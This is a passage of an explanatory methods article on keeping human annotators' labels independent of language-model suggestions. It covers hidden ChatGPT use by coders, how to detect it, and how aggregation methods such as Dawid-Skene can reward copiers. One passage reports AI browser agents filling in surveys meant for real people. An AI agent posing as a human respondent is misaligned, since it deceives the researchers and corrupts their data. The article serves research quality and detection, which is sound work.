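Anonymity also has a drawback, because Ruth wouldn't know that the argument came from a former nurse. Ines would have to put what she knows into words, for example by explaining that nurses on her old ward kept paper lists because the software had lost shifts. The facilitator's summary is also a shared influence, since everybody reads it before revising. If the facilitator reports that four of five coders chose "trust", the fifth may simply join the majority. Circulating the reasons first and the count only at the end would reduce that risk, but a facilitator who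 chooses which reasons to include would still have a lot of influence.

### When a language model proposes the compromise

A language model could do the facilitator's job, and in CollabCoder it does part of it. Jie Gao, who also led the CoAIcoder study, built CollabCoder with colleagues for pairs of coders doing open coding. Each coder works in a private space and can see the other's progress but not their codes. Once both have finished, the program shows their codes side by side, scores how similar each pair of codes is in meaning, and sorts the pairs by score. If the coders can't agree on a final code, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 suggests three, based on the passage, both coders' codes, the words they highlighted and how certain they said they were.

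Eight pairs tried both CollabCoder and Atlas.ti Web on sets of 15 book reviews. With CollabCoder they discussed the codes for all 15 reviews and talked for about 24 minutes. With Atlas.ti Web they discussed an average of 4.5 codes and talked for about 11 minutes. They therefore discussed more of their disagreements with CollabCoder. One participant worried that the similarity scores made people feel "a need to get high similarity on every code", even where two different codes were reasonable.

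The study also reports agreement of about 1 with CollabCoder and 0.06 with Atlas.ti Web. CollabCoder has a button that replaces both coders' original codes with the code they agreed on and then recalculates kappa. The result is bound to be near 1, so it doesn't measure the coders' judgement. A team using such a tool should report the kappa from before the replacement.

Even that earlier kappa wouldn't come from fully separate judgements. CollabCoder hides each coder's work from the other, but GPT-3.5 gives both of them suggestions during open coding, after a delay of about five seconds. On average, participants used those suggestions, as they were or as a starting point, for 77% of their codes.

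The model clearly influences both coders when they merge their codes. In at least three of the eight pairs, every final code came from one of GPT's proposals, and in another pair 40% did. One of the three pairs hurried and, as *CollabCoder* puts it, used GPT for "another round of coding". This doesn't harm the original codes if the team has saved them, and the pair were making a joint decision anyway, but it does harm the codebook. If Ines writes "keeps a private backup" and Tom writes "satisfied with the software", a model may propose "cautious acceptance", which sounds fair to both but leaves out the backup. After hundreds of such compromises, the codebook may reflect the model's tendencies more than either coder's reading.

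With a fixed codebook there may be no compromise to propose, and a model that settles a dispute between "trust" and "distrust" is casting a deciding vote. That can be useful. Two 70% accurate coders who work without suggestions are both right on 49% of answers and disagree on 42%. If a 70% accurate model with unrelated errors decides the disputed answers, the final labels are right on

0.49 + 0.42 × 0.7 = 78.4%

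which is what a third independent coder would achieve. But suppose the same model has already shown both coders its suggestions and they adopted half of them. Accuracy is then only 72.1%, because the model wins every dispute about its own mistakes, and the coders can overrule it only if both of them do so from the start. A team that wants a model to settle disputes should therefore keep that model out of the first pass.

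CollabCoder's designers suggest two further precautions. The model could propose codes only when coders ask, or it could wait until a coder has proposed a final code and then improve only the wording. The second seems safer, since the coders would have settled the meaning themselves. Working in pairs may also offer some protection, as it seemed to for the programming students in Daryanto and colleagues' study, but it isn't always enough, as the hurried pair in the CollabCoder study shows.

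Comparing CollabCoder with Atlas.ti Web can't isolate the effect of the proposed compromises, because the two programs differ in many other ways. A direct test would give many pairs of coders the same disagreements and randomly assign each pair to settle them without a model's proposals, with proposals from one model, or with proposals from another. If pairs who used the same model produced more similar codebooks than pairs who used no model, and the two models led to different codebooks, the extra similarity would have come from the models.

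## Keeping unassisted coders from using AI unseen

Even if a team keeps its own model out of the first pass, the labels can still come from a model, because any coder can open ChatGPT in another tab. Suppose Tom and Ruth work from home in different cities, with only the interviews and the codebook. Each pastes the nurse's remark about her paper list into ChatGPT and enters the label it returns. Both labels now come from the same model, which the project never supplied, and their files look just like those of coders who worked without AI.

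If two of five 70% accurate coders copy every answer from the same 70% accurate model, the majority vote is right on 78.4% of answers instead of 83.7%. Three coders working independently would be just as accurate.

In a control group, hidden AI use also makes the effect of the model's suggestions look smaller. On the same assumptions, a coder working alone agrees with the model on 58% of answers, and one who sees its suggestions and adopts half of them agrees on 79%, an increase of 21 percentage points. If 30% of the control group secretly copy the model, the group's agreement with it rises to about 71% and the measured effect falls to 8 points. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* had a control group of crowdworkers, so any hidden use of GPT-4 there would have made its suggestions look less influential than they were.

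### How common hidden use is

Most of the evidence comes from tasks in which people write text. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected free text through crowdsourcing had noticed AI-generated responses. A researcher could be among the 44 after seeing one suspicious answer in thousands, so the figure doesn't measure how common such responses are. It may be too high because researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to reply, or too low because some may have missed AI text in their own data.

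Velutharambath and colleagues also repeat a common estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text. The estimate comes from experiments in the summer of 2023 on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where researchers hire people for online tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) collected only 46 summaries of medical abstracts on Mechanical Turk. Their classifier marked 15 (33%) as AI-written at a strict threshold and 21 (46%) at a looser one. In a follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated the share at about a third. The researchers chose summarization partly because it is laborious for people and easy for models, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to an average.

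Another popular figure, 34%, comes from *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025). It is the share of participants who said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions, not the share of answers that a model wrote. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the participants used a model this way sometimes and fewer than a tenth very frequently.

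A newer study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), observed the behaviour directly and found much less of it. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records. Although 68% of them had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, they had used it on only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and the rate did not rise over more than three years. Only 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and by the study's figures even they had help on only 5% or 6% of what they submitted.

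About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so people used AI for such questions in roughly 0.5% of all submissions. This is the best available guide to how often people let a model choose a label. The rate in annotation may be higher, because Sehgal and colleagues recorded only ChatGPT use, although most participants also used other AI services, and because AI help was more common in longer and better-paid tasks. No published measurement appears to cover long labelling jobs.

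AI use seems to depend heavily on the platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same survey on two platforms and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk as likely AI users. In *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research* (Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher, 2024), workers also reported much more frequent use on Mechanical Turk.

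But people who use a model to write their text don't necessarily use it to choose their labels. Only 67% of the people Xu and Malkin flagged passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others, even though every model they tried answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some participants used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without paying attention. If a team hired such people as coders, their labels would be bad but wouldn't come from a model.

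### Why text detectors can't check a label

Text detectors look for patterns in wording, so they can't check a coder who only picks labels such as "distrust" from a menu. They also make many mistakes on full sentences. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked GPT-4 to pick out AI-written survey answers, and it flagged 42% of those collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

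A team could ask coders to write a one-sentence reason for some of their labels, which would at least give the team some text to examine. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents complete a survey that 3,242 people had also taken. The agents' written answers differed from people's far more than their ratings or timing did. These are average differences, however, and identifying one respondent is harder. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), detectors did little better than chance when an agent had completed the whole survey in character. Looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the detection score from 0.61 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

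Ordinary agreement statistics may not expose copying from AI either. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a test of whether a model can replace one person in a group of annotators without noticeably changing Krippendorff's alpha. If a model passes, alpha won't reveal a coder who copies its labels.

### Speed checks, warnings and supervision

A speed check is useful for catching people who click without reading, but a coder who copies from ChatGPT can easily pass it. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI text in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 mentioned unusually fast completion as a warning sign. In Xu and Malkin's study, however, suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the Prolific experiments, people who admitted using AI were 22% faster, but the journal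 version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, reports no significant time saving where the researchers had made copying harder.

The best evidence on warnings and copy-paste limits comes from the same Prolific experiments. Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 people to different versions of the summary task and estimated how much AI use remained:

| | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
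|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking participants not to use AI did little on its own to reduce estimated use, but combining the request with an obstacle cut the estimate by more than 40%. The request had a much larger effect on self-reported use, which fell from 15.8% to 3.0% without any obstacle, so some participants may have responded by hiding their use of AI.

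Warnings work better on some AI agents. Xu and Malkin told agents to fill in their survey, with and without a page asking for real people's opinions and no use of AI. Claude's browser agent completed 17 of 30 surveys without the page and none of 30 with it, while Perplexity's completed 21 without it and 7 with it. Such a request takes little effort to add, so it makes sense to include one, but it may have little effect on people who expect to be paid anyway. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions with AI help in studies whose instructions prohibited it, and the researchers who ran those studies had paid for all 60.

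Blocking copy and paste can make the data worse. When Xu and Malkin blocked both on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and another 14% appeared to have tampered with the page's scripts. They recommend allowing copying and recording it instead. Recording helps less with labels, because their main warning sign is that someone copies survey text and later pastes in text from elsewhere. A coder who asks ChatGPT about the nurse's remark doesn't need to paste anything back, and if she photographs the screen with her phone, she doesn't need to copy anything either.

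Some of the researchers surveyed prefer small in-house groups whose work they can check. None of these studies measured how much AI use this prevents, and an employee working from home can open ChatGPT as easily as a crowdworker can. Supervising coders in a room without phones or internet access removes the opportunity. This is expensive, and in-house coders often know one another and the project, which Krippendorff warned can inflate agreement. But a team doesn't need to supervise all the coding. If it measures agreement on 200 answers that take a minute each, each coder needs only 3 hours and 20 minutes in the room.

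### Scoring agreement that the model can't explain

If a team can't supervise its coders, it can check their labels for signs of copying from AI. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) scores each coder by how far she agrees with other coders beyond what a model's labels would predict. The method doesn't need known correct answers.

The team has a model label the same items, then groups the items by the model's label. Within each group, the team finds which pairs of labels occur on the same item more often than chance would predict. With only "trust" and "distrust", these are normally matching labels. For each of a coder's items, the team picks another coder at random. The first coder gains a point if the two agree on that item, and loses a point if her label matches the other coder's label on a randomly chosen item from the same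 group. Her score is the average over all her items.

The subtraction removes agreement that comes only from following the model. A coder who copies the model writes "trust" for every answer the model labelled "trust". Within that group, he therefore matches a colleague's label equally often whether the two labels belong to the same answer or to different ones.

Suppose Ines and Ruth label 100 answers honestly and Tom copies the model's labels. The model labels 50 answers "trust" and 50 "distrust". In each group of 50, Ines and Ruth each disagree with the model on 10 answers, including 5 where both do. They agree with each other on those 5 and on the 35 where both accept the model's label, which is 80% of the group. Ines's label on one randomly chosen answer from the group would match Ruth's label on a separately chosen one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

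| Pair | Match on the same answer | Match on random answers in the group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines and Ruth | 80% | 68% | 0.12 |
| Ines and Tom | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Ruth and Tom | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Every pair agrees on 80% of the answers and has a kappa of 0.6, so the usual statistics don't distinguish Tom from Ines and Ruth. Ines and Ruth each score 0.06 when averaged over their two colleagues, while Tom scores 0. If Ruth had copied as well, Ines would also have scored 0, because nobody would be left to confirm Ines's answers where they differed from the model's.

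### What the method assumes and how well it works

The method works only if the team's model resembles the one the copiers use. After the items are sorted by the model's labels, honest coders must still agree with one another more than copiers agree with honest coders or with other copiers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this condition with five language models and found it generally held when the team and the copiers used the same model, but not always when they used different ones. If the team doesn't know which model to suspect, the researchers suggest calculating the score with several models and keeping each coder's lowest.

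Their guarantee also covers only simple cheating, in which a coder judges some items honestly and copies or guesses the rest. It doesn't cover a coder who forms her own view of every answer and then changes her mind after consulting ChatGPT. Catching every such strategy would require the team's model labels to explain nearly all of the copiers' agreement, which they didn't do in the tests.

To see how well the score identifies cheaters, the researchers took existing labels from crowdworkers and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Some of these submitted GPT-4's labels, some guessed, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The figures show how often a real worker scored higher than a cheater, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing:

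| Task | Plain agreement | Agreement beyond chance | Agreement beyond chance and the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between chatbot answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Taking the model into account made a large difference only for the preferences. This helps most when many coders copy the same model. If copiers are rare or use different models, they look like outliers, and older methods catch them about as well.

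These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method detects GPT-4 users, because the simulated copiers never edited a label and the team's labels also came from GPT-4. However, the researchers counted all the original workers as honest, and any who weren't would have made the method look worse than it is. Nobody has yet tested it on coders known to have used AI secretly.

### The honest coder who agrees with the model

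The score measures what a coder's labels add to the model's, not how she arrived at them. If Ruth reads every answer carefully and reaches the model's label each time, she scores 0, just like Tom. When the model is very accurate, this could happen to most good coders. Any remaining agreement among them would then come largely from shared mistakes, and coders would score higher for making them. Zhang, Pang and colleagues therefore recommend the method for subjective tasks and for tasks where human experts are still the standard.

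Honest coders could easily outnumber copiers among those with low scores. Suppose 5 of 100 coders copy, and the team picks a cutoff that catches 80% of copiers and wrongly flags 15% of honest coders. These rates are realistic for a test that scores about 0.9 on the scale above. The team would flag 4 copiers and about 14 honest coders, so withholding pay from everyone flagged would be unfair to most of them.

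A fairer response is to ask the flagged coders to label some new answers under supervision. If Ruth still agrees with the model just as often, she probably chose her earlier labels herself. If Tom's agreement drops from 100% to 75% on similar answers, the team has a much better reason to discard his earlier labels.

Removing everyone with a low score from a control group would leave people who disagree with the model unusually often, so the comparison would exaggerate the effect of showing suggestions. Velutharambath and colleagues advise reporting results both before and after filtering, which would at least show readers how much the conclusion depends on it.

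## Testing and combining the finished labels

When the coding is finished, a team has a table of labels and a figure for agreement. The figure can't show whether the coders judged separately, because copying coders and separate coders can produce the same one. Take the five coders from the earlier example, who are each right 70% of the time and adopt half the suggestions of a 70% accurate model. Any two of them agree on 68.5% of answers. So would any two coders who never saw a suggestion and were each right 80.4% of the time, and the votes of the two groups would look much the same:

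| | Adopt half the suggestions | Judge separately |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one coder | 70% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between two coders | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Votes of 5–0 | 35% | 34% |
| Votes of 4–1 | 38% | 42% |
| Votes of 3–2 | 27% | 25% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 75.2% | 94.5% |

A team can't tell from the labels alone whether a group's majority is right 75% or 95% of the time. It also needs labels that coders made without suggestions, a record of the suggestions, or answers it already knows. Five tests use this extra information. Random assignment comes first because it gives the strongest evidence that the suggestions caused the agreement.

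### Hiding suggestions at random

Suppose Ines, Ruth, Tom and a fourth coder, Maya, all label the same 100 interview answers as "trust" or "distrust". For each answer, the software randomly picks two of the four to see the model's suggestion, so each coder sees suggestions for about half of the answers. If the labels made with and without suggestions differ by more than chance would explain, the suggestions are responsible, because a strict or careless coder is equally likely to be in either group.

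It's important to pick a new pair of coders to see the suggestions for each answer. If the same two coders saw them throughout the project, there would be only six possible pairs, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six.

This design requires software that can turn off suggestions for individual answers. It does not detect any influence that also affects the unassisted condition, such as habits learned from the model or private use of ChatGPT.

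### Agreement within and between the groups

For each answer, the team counts how many of the two assisted coders chose the model's label, and how many of the two unassisted coders chose it without having seen it. Here are the invented results for the 100 answers:

| | Both unassisted coders chose it | One did | Neither did | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assisted coders chose it | 42 | 23 | 14 | 79 |
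| One did | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Neither did | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 48 | 30 | 22 | 100 |

With only two codes, a pair agrees if both coders chose the model's label or neither did. The assisted pair therefore agreed on 79 + 3 = 82 answers, and the unassisted pair on 48 + 22 = 70.

To compare the groups, the team pairs each assisted coder with each unassisted one, which gives four pairs per answer. On 44 answers (42 + 2), all four coders gave the same label, so all four pairs match. On 14 answers, the assisted coders both chose the model's label and the unassisted coders both rejected it, so no pair matches. On the other 42 answers, two of the four pairs match. The total is 44 × 4 + 42 × 2 = 260 matches out of 400, or 65%.

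Agreement was 82% among assisted coders and 70% among unassisted ones, but only 65% between the two groups. If the suggestions had only helped coders avoid slips, agreement between the groups should have been at least as high as among unassisted coders. The assisted coders instead moved closer to one another and away from their colleagues, which is a bad result on this test.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. The four coders split two against two on 20 answers. If the suggestions had no effect, the random draw would put the two assisted coders on the same side a third of the time, or on about 7 of the 20 answers. They were on the same side on 14, and chose the model's label each time. The probability of 14 or more by chance is about 1 in 1,100. The team can conclude that the suggestions changed the labels, so it shouldn't count the 82% as agreement between separate judgements.

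The comparison doesn't show who was right, though. On those 14 answers, the suggestions may have misled the assisted coders or pointed them to a sentence that the others had overlooked. An expert who doesn't know which coders saw a suggestion could label the 14 answers. If one code is very common, the team should also compare the groups using kappa.

### Overlap with the model's suggestions

The same table shows how far coders moved towards the model's labels. The assisted coders chose the model's label 2 × 79 + 18 = 176 times out of 200 (88%), compared with 2 × 48 + 30 = 126 times (63%) for the unassisted coders.

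If each coder adopts a suggestion with probability *a* and otherwise judges alone, then 0.63 + 0.37*a* = 0.88, so *a* is about 0.68. Coders who adopted 68% of the suggestions would agree with each other on about 81% of answers and with unassisted coders on about 65%, very close to the figures in the example. If the model were as accurate as the coders, their error correlation would be 0.68², or 0.46, and five of them would count as 1.8 independent coders.

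This test needs the saved suggestions and a baseline, which can be the coders' own first pass. Without the baseline, an overlap of 88% means little, because careful coders and an accurate model would also overlap. A large rise in overlap over the baseline is a warning, and it makes the labels unfit for scoring the model, as the inflated scores in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment showed. But the rise counts good suggestions that coders accepted as well as bad ones. A team with no unassisted labels can at least use the method already described for detecting hidden copying, and score the agreement that the model's labels don't predict.

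### Suggestions that are wrong on purpose

A team can separate good suggestions from bad ones by planting some that it knows are wrong. Suppose it takes 20 answers whose labels are beyond dispute and shows the opposite label as the model's suggestion for each. Coders who see no suggestions make almost no mistakes on these answers. Tom and Ruth each accept 8 of the 20 wrong suggestions, 7 of them on the same answers.

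Each coder accepted 8 of the 20 false suggestions (40%), and they mostly accepted the same ones. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about 3 (0.4 × 0.4 × 20). If they had missed different mistakes, they would still have been careless, but they could have caught each other's errors.

The result depends on how plausible the planted mistakes are, since people catch mistyped digits far more often than misapplied definitions, as in the greenhouse gas study by Beck, Eckman and colleagues. The best mistakes to plant are ones the model has made on answers with trusted labels. Twenty planted answers give only a rough figure, since 8 acceptances out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 61%. The team has to keep the planted answers out of the final dataset and should tell coders about them afterwards, because coders who find out earlier may check more carefully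 than usual.

### Error correlation on known answers

If the team has trusted labels from people who never saw the suggestions, it can measure conditional independence directly, by calculating the correlation between two coders' errors. Suppose Ruth and Tom are each wrong on 60 of 200 answers, and both are wrong on 30. Independent errors would overlap on 0.3 × 0.3 × 200 = 18 answers. The correlation is

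(0.15 − 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.29

so the pair counts as about 1.6 independent coders.

Some of the correlation between the models' errors may come from hard items. To check, Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each model's errors within each group. This keeps the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between the models. The average correlation was 0.391 in the real data and 0.060 after shuffling, and none of the 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as high as the real one.

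A high error correlation shows that agreement is weak evidence, but not whether the suggestions, the training or the codebook caused the correlation. The correlation is also hard to measure for accurate coders. If two coders each get 10 of 100 answers wrong, they will share one error on average by chance, and a second shared error could easily be chance too. The test can't be used where there is no right answer, as in most open coding.

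### AltRA-Test and shared biases

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to decide whether a model can replace a human coder when nobody knows the right answers. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if the replacement doesn't lower Krippendorff's alpha by more than a small margin. By default, the margin is a tenth of the disagreement among the humans, so if their alpha is 0.6, the mixed panel's can be up to 0.04 lower.

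To find out what happens when coders share a bias, they simulated 200 items with four possible labels and six coders. Each item had one tempting wrong label, and a biased coder who made an error chose that label half the time. A "worse" model made errors more often than the simulated humans, and a "better" one made them less often. The table gives the percentage that passed this test and an older one, the Alt-Test:

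| | Humans and model share the bias | Only the humans have it |
|---|---|---|
| AltRA-Test: worse models | 2% | 2% |
| AltRA-Test: better models | 100% | 91% |
| Alt-Test: worse models | 1% | 18% |
| Alt-Test: better models | 98% | 90% |

The new test rarely accepted a worse model in either case. It rejected some better models when only the humans were biased, because the labels from a model that avoids a common human mistake match human labels less often.

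This is a mild kind of shared bias, however. The simulated coders tended towards the same wrong label, but they made their errors independently, so knowing that one coder was wrong on an item gave almost no information about whether another was. The simulations don't cover coders who copy a model and are therefore wrong on the same items. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with the human coders.

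The test can also give the wrong result if the human coders have already seen the model's suggestions. Suppose the coders are right 85% of the time and the model 65%, with two equally common labels. If the coders work alone, their alpha is 0.49, and replacing one of them with the model reduces it to 0.30, so the model fails. If the same coders first adopt half of the model's suggestions, their alpha is 0.48 and the replacement raises it to 0.56, so the model passes even though its accuracy has not changed. A team should therefore run this test only on first-pass labels.

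Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. They recommend using the test only when the humans' alpha is at least 0.2, since a model that answered at random sometimes passed when alpha was below 0.1. They also suggest two variants for teams that want to preserve differences between coders. One runs the test separately for each group of people. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when everyone's labels were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other variant also fails a model that makes the panel agree too much.

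### When trained coders agree and an expert disagrees

The tests so far mostly treat unassisted coders as the standard. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, instead had an outside expert judge human and model coding in the same way. Three trained coders and five language models applied a codebook of 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform for schools. Each message could have several codes. The researchers measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of codes two coders both used divided by the number that either used. Agreement averaged 0.52 between two human coders and 0.30 between a human and a model.

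The expert, a researcher who had a doctorate in education and had taught in schools, then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In the comparisons between a human and a model, the expert preferred the human's codes 265 times and the model's 250 times, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.537). This result does not support the conclusion that the models coded worse, which most teams would draw from the earlier figures. The choice of model mattered more than whether the coder was a human or a model. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its decided comparisons against human coders, and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37%.

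For some codes, the human coders seem to have missed the same valid uses. They agreed fairly well on when to use a code for developing English language skills, with a similarity of 0.48. But when only one of two code sets included it, the expert endorsed its use 61% of the time if a model had applied it and 30% if a person had. By contrast, for "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adapting support to pupils' levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the human uses and 27% of the models'. The coders had calibrated together over three rounds and written a shared protocol, so they may have learned the same narrow reading of certain codes without any AI suggestions.

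The case against the human coders is not very strong, because it rests on one expert. Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might have sided with the human coders. Half of the codes had no more than about 18 disputed uses, and with so many codes, a few would favour the models by chance. The expert may also have preferred more codes per message. The three highest-ranked models applied 1.64 to 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for the humans, while GPT-4o, which left 41% of messages uncoded, ranked last.

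Even so, blind judging is worth copying, preferably with several experts. It can reveal errors that a team's coders all picked up from their shared training, which comparing those coders with each other cannot reveal.

### How the Dawid-Skene method combines labels

After testing its labels, a team has to combine them. A majority vote gives careless coders as much weight as careful ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed an alternative for medical records, where several clinicians may record different answers for the same patient. Their method estimates how often each person makes each kind of mistake, even when nobody knows the true answers.

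For the interview answers, it works like this:

1. Guess the true label of each answer, usually from the votes.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth, and estimate how common each label is and how often each coder writes "trust" or "distrust" when the truth is "distrust", and when it is "trust".
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

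Toloka, a crowdsourcing company that provides software for the method, calls step 2 the M-step and step 3 the E-step. In step 3, the probability that an answer is really "distrust" is proportional to

P(distrust) × P(Ines's label | distrust) × P(Ruth's label | distrust) × P(Tom's label | distrust) × …

The program does the same for "trust" and scales the two results so they add up to 1. A coder who is usually right moves the result a lot, and one who guesses hardly moves it.

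The multiplication is correct only if the coders are conditionally independent. If Tom copied Ruth, his label adds no information, but the formula still counts it as separate evidence.

### How the method can reward copiers

Suppose three coders accept every suggestion from a model that is right 70% of the time, while Ines and Ruth work separately and are each right 90% of the time. The three copiers always outvote them, so the method's estimate of every answer in step 1 is the model's label. In step 2, the copiers match these estimates perfectly, while Ines and Ruth each match them only 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time. In step 3, the method therefore relies entirely on the copiers, and nothing changes after that.

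| | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated by the method |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three copiers | 70% | 100% |
| Ines and Ruth | 90% | 66% |

Ines and Ruth both contradict the model on about 250 of 1,000 answers, and they are right on 243 of those, but the method rejects their answer every time. It also gives every label a probability close to 1, and a team that used its estimates to decide whom to rehire would keep the annotators who copy the model.

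Better starting values don't solve the problem. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which combined the labels of two language models, used 400 human labels to set the method's starting values. In the example with three copiers, even starting from everyone's true accuracy wouldn't help. On answers where Ines and Ruth both contradict the model, the method gives the model's label a probability of 14% in the first round, 43% in the second and 92% in the third. Three coders who were each right only 70% of the time and erred independently would be very unlikely to always agree, so the method raises its estimates of their accuracy.

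The Dawid-Skene method can also reproduce the model's answers when the copiers are a minority. In the earlier example of hidden AI use, two of five coders copied a model, everyone was 70% accurate, and a simple vote was right on 78.4% of answers. On the same labels, Dawid-Skene ends with the model's answers and so is right on only 70%. It estimates that the two copiers are nearly perfect and the other three are 58% accurate, though all five are equally accurate.

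*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) includes an example with three annotators in which a method that assumes conditional independence assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong label, even when given each annotator's true accuracy. The paper also proves that adding more annotators doesn't necessarily remove such errors.

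The method is still useful for coders who differ in skill and actually worked separately. A team should apply it to first-pass labels, and only after checking for dependence.

### Methods that allow for dependence

Some newer methods try to learn the dependence from the labels. *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) divides each true label into subtypes. "Distrust" might include both open complaints and remarks that praise the software but mention a backup. If Tom and Ruth both usually miss the second kind, the method can learn that their shared "trust" is weak evidence against "distrust". Across 17 real datasets, it had higher average accuracy than any of the 10 established methods it was compared with.

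Those datasets are from before coders had suggestions from language models, so they show that the method can handle shared confusion but not whether it can handle copied suggestions. The choice of method may also matter less than it seems. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), by the same three researchers, found that a simple majority vote beats most of the statistical models on many real datasets.

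Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, combine the scores of language models that grade text. They assume that each score reflects both the text's quality and hidden influences shared by several graders, such as a liking for long answers. From the way the scores vary together, CARE tries to separate quality from these other influences. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote. Here is the accuracy of two versions of CARE on four of the benchmarks:

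| | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER (the better of two answers) | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| SHP (the preferred reply) | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize (the better summary) | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

The gains are sometimes large, but so is the risk of choosing the wrong method. On PKU-BETTER, Dawid-Skene was 15 percentage points worse than counting votes, and on SHP, one version of CARE also did worse than counting votes.

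A more basic difficulty in using CARE for human coders who share a model is that it normally assumes the strongest influence common to all the graders is quality. If most coders follow the model's suggestions, those suggestions could be the strongest common influence, and CARE would then wrongly treat their influence as quality. When that assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues recommend using a small set of human-rated examples, which someone still has to judge separately. Kohli also found that standard methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that nine models lost through their dependence, even with access to the correct answers.

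A team that recorded the AI's suggestions doesn't have to guess what the common influence was. In the example with three copiers, the team could see from the record that the three always accepted the suggestion, and count them as one vote. A majority vote between that single vote and the labels from Ines and Ruth is right on 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.7 = 93.6% of answers, compared with 70% for the Dawid-Skene method. If coders accept only some suggestions, the team can use a sample with known answers to estimate how often each coder accepts good and bad ones, and weight their labels accordingly.

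### What to report

Other researchers can only repeat these tests if the team publishes enough information:

| What to state | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Which coders saw which suggestions, and whether before or after their first label | Decide which labels count as separate judgements |
| The model, its version, the prompt and the dates of use | Repeat the procedure and look for the model's known weaknesses |
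| The suggestions themselves | Measure overlap and find shared mistakes |
| First-pass labels | Calculate agreement before any influence |
| Agreement before and after assistance, on the same items | See how much the suggestions changed |
| Every coder's label, under a pseudonym, as well as the consensus label | Measure error correlation, combine the labels differently, or recover minority readings |

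The team should save each suggestion when the coder sees it, because the model's name isn't enough to reconstruct it later. Liu and colleagues list each model's exact identifier and, where available, the dates they used it. But when they reran four of the models with the same settings, one gave identical codes for only 71% of messages.

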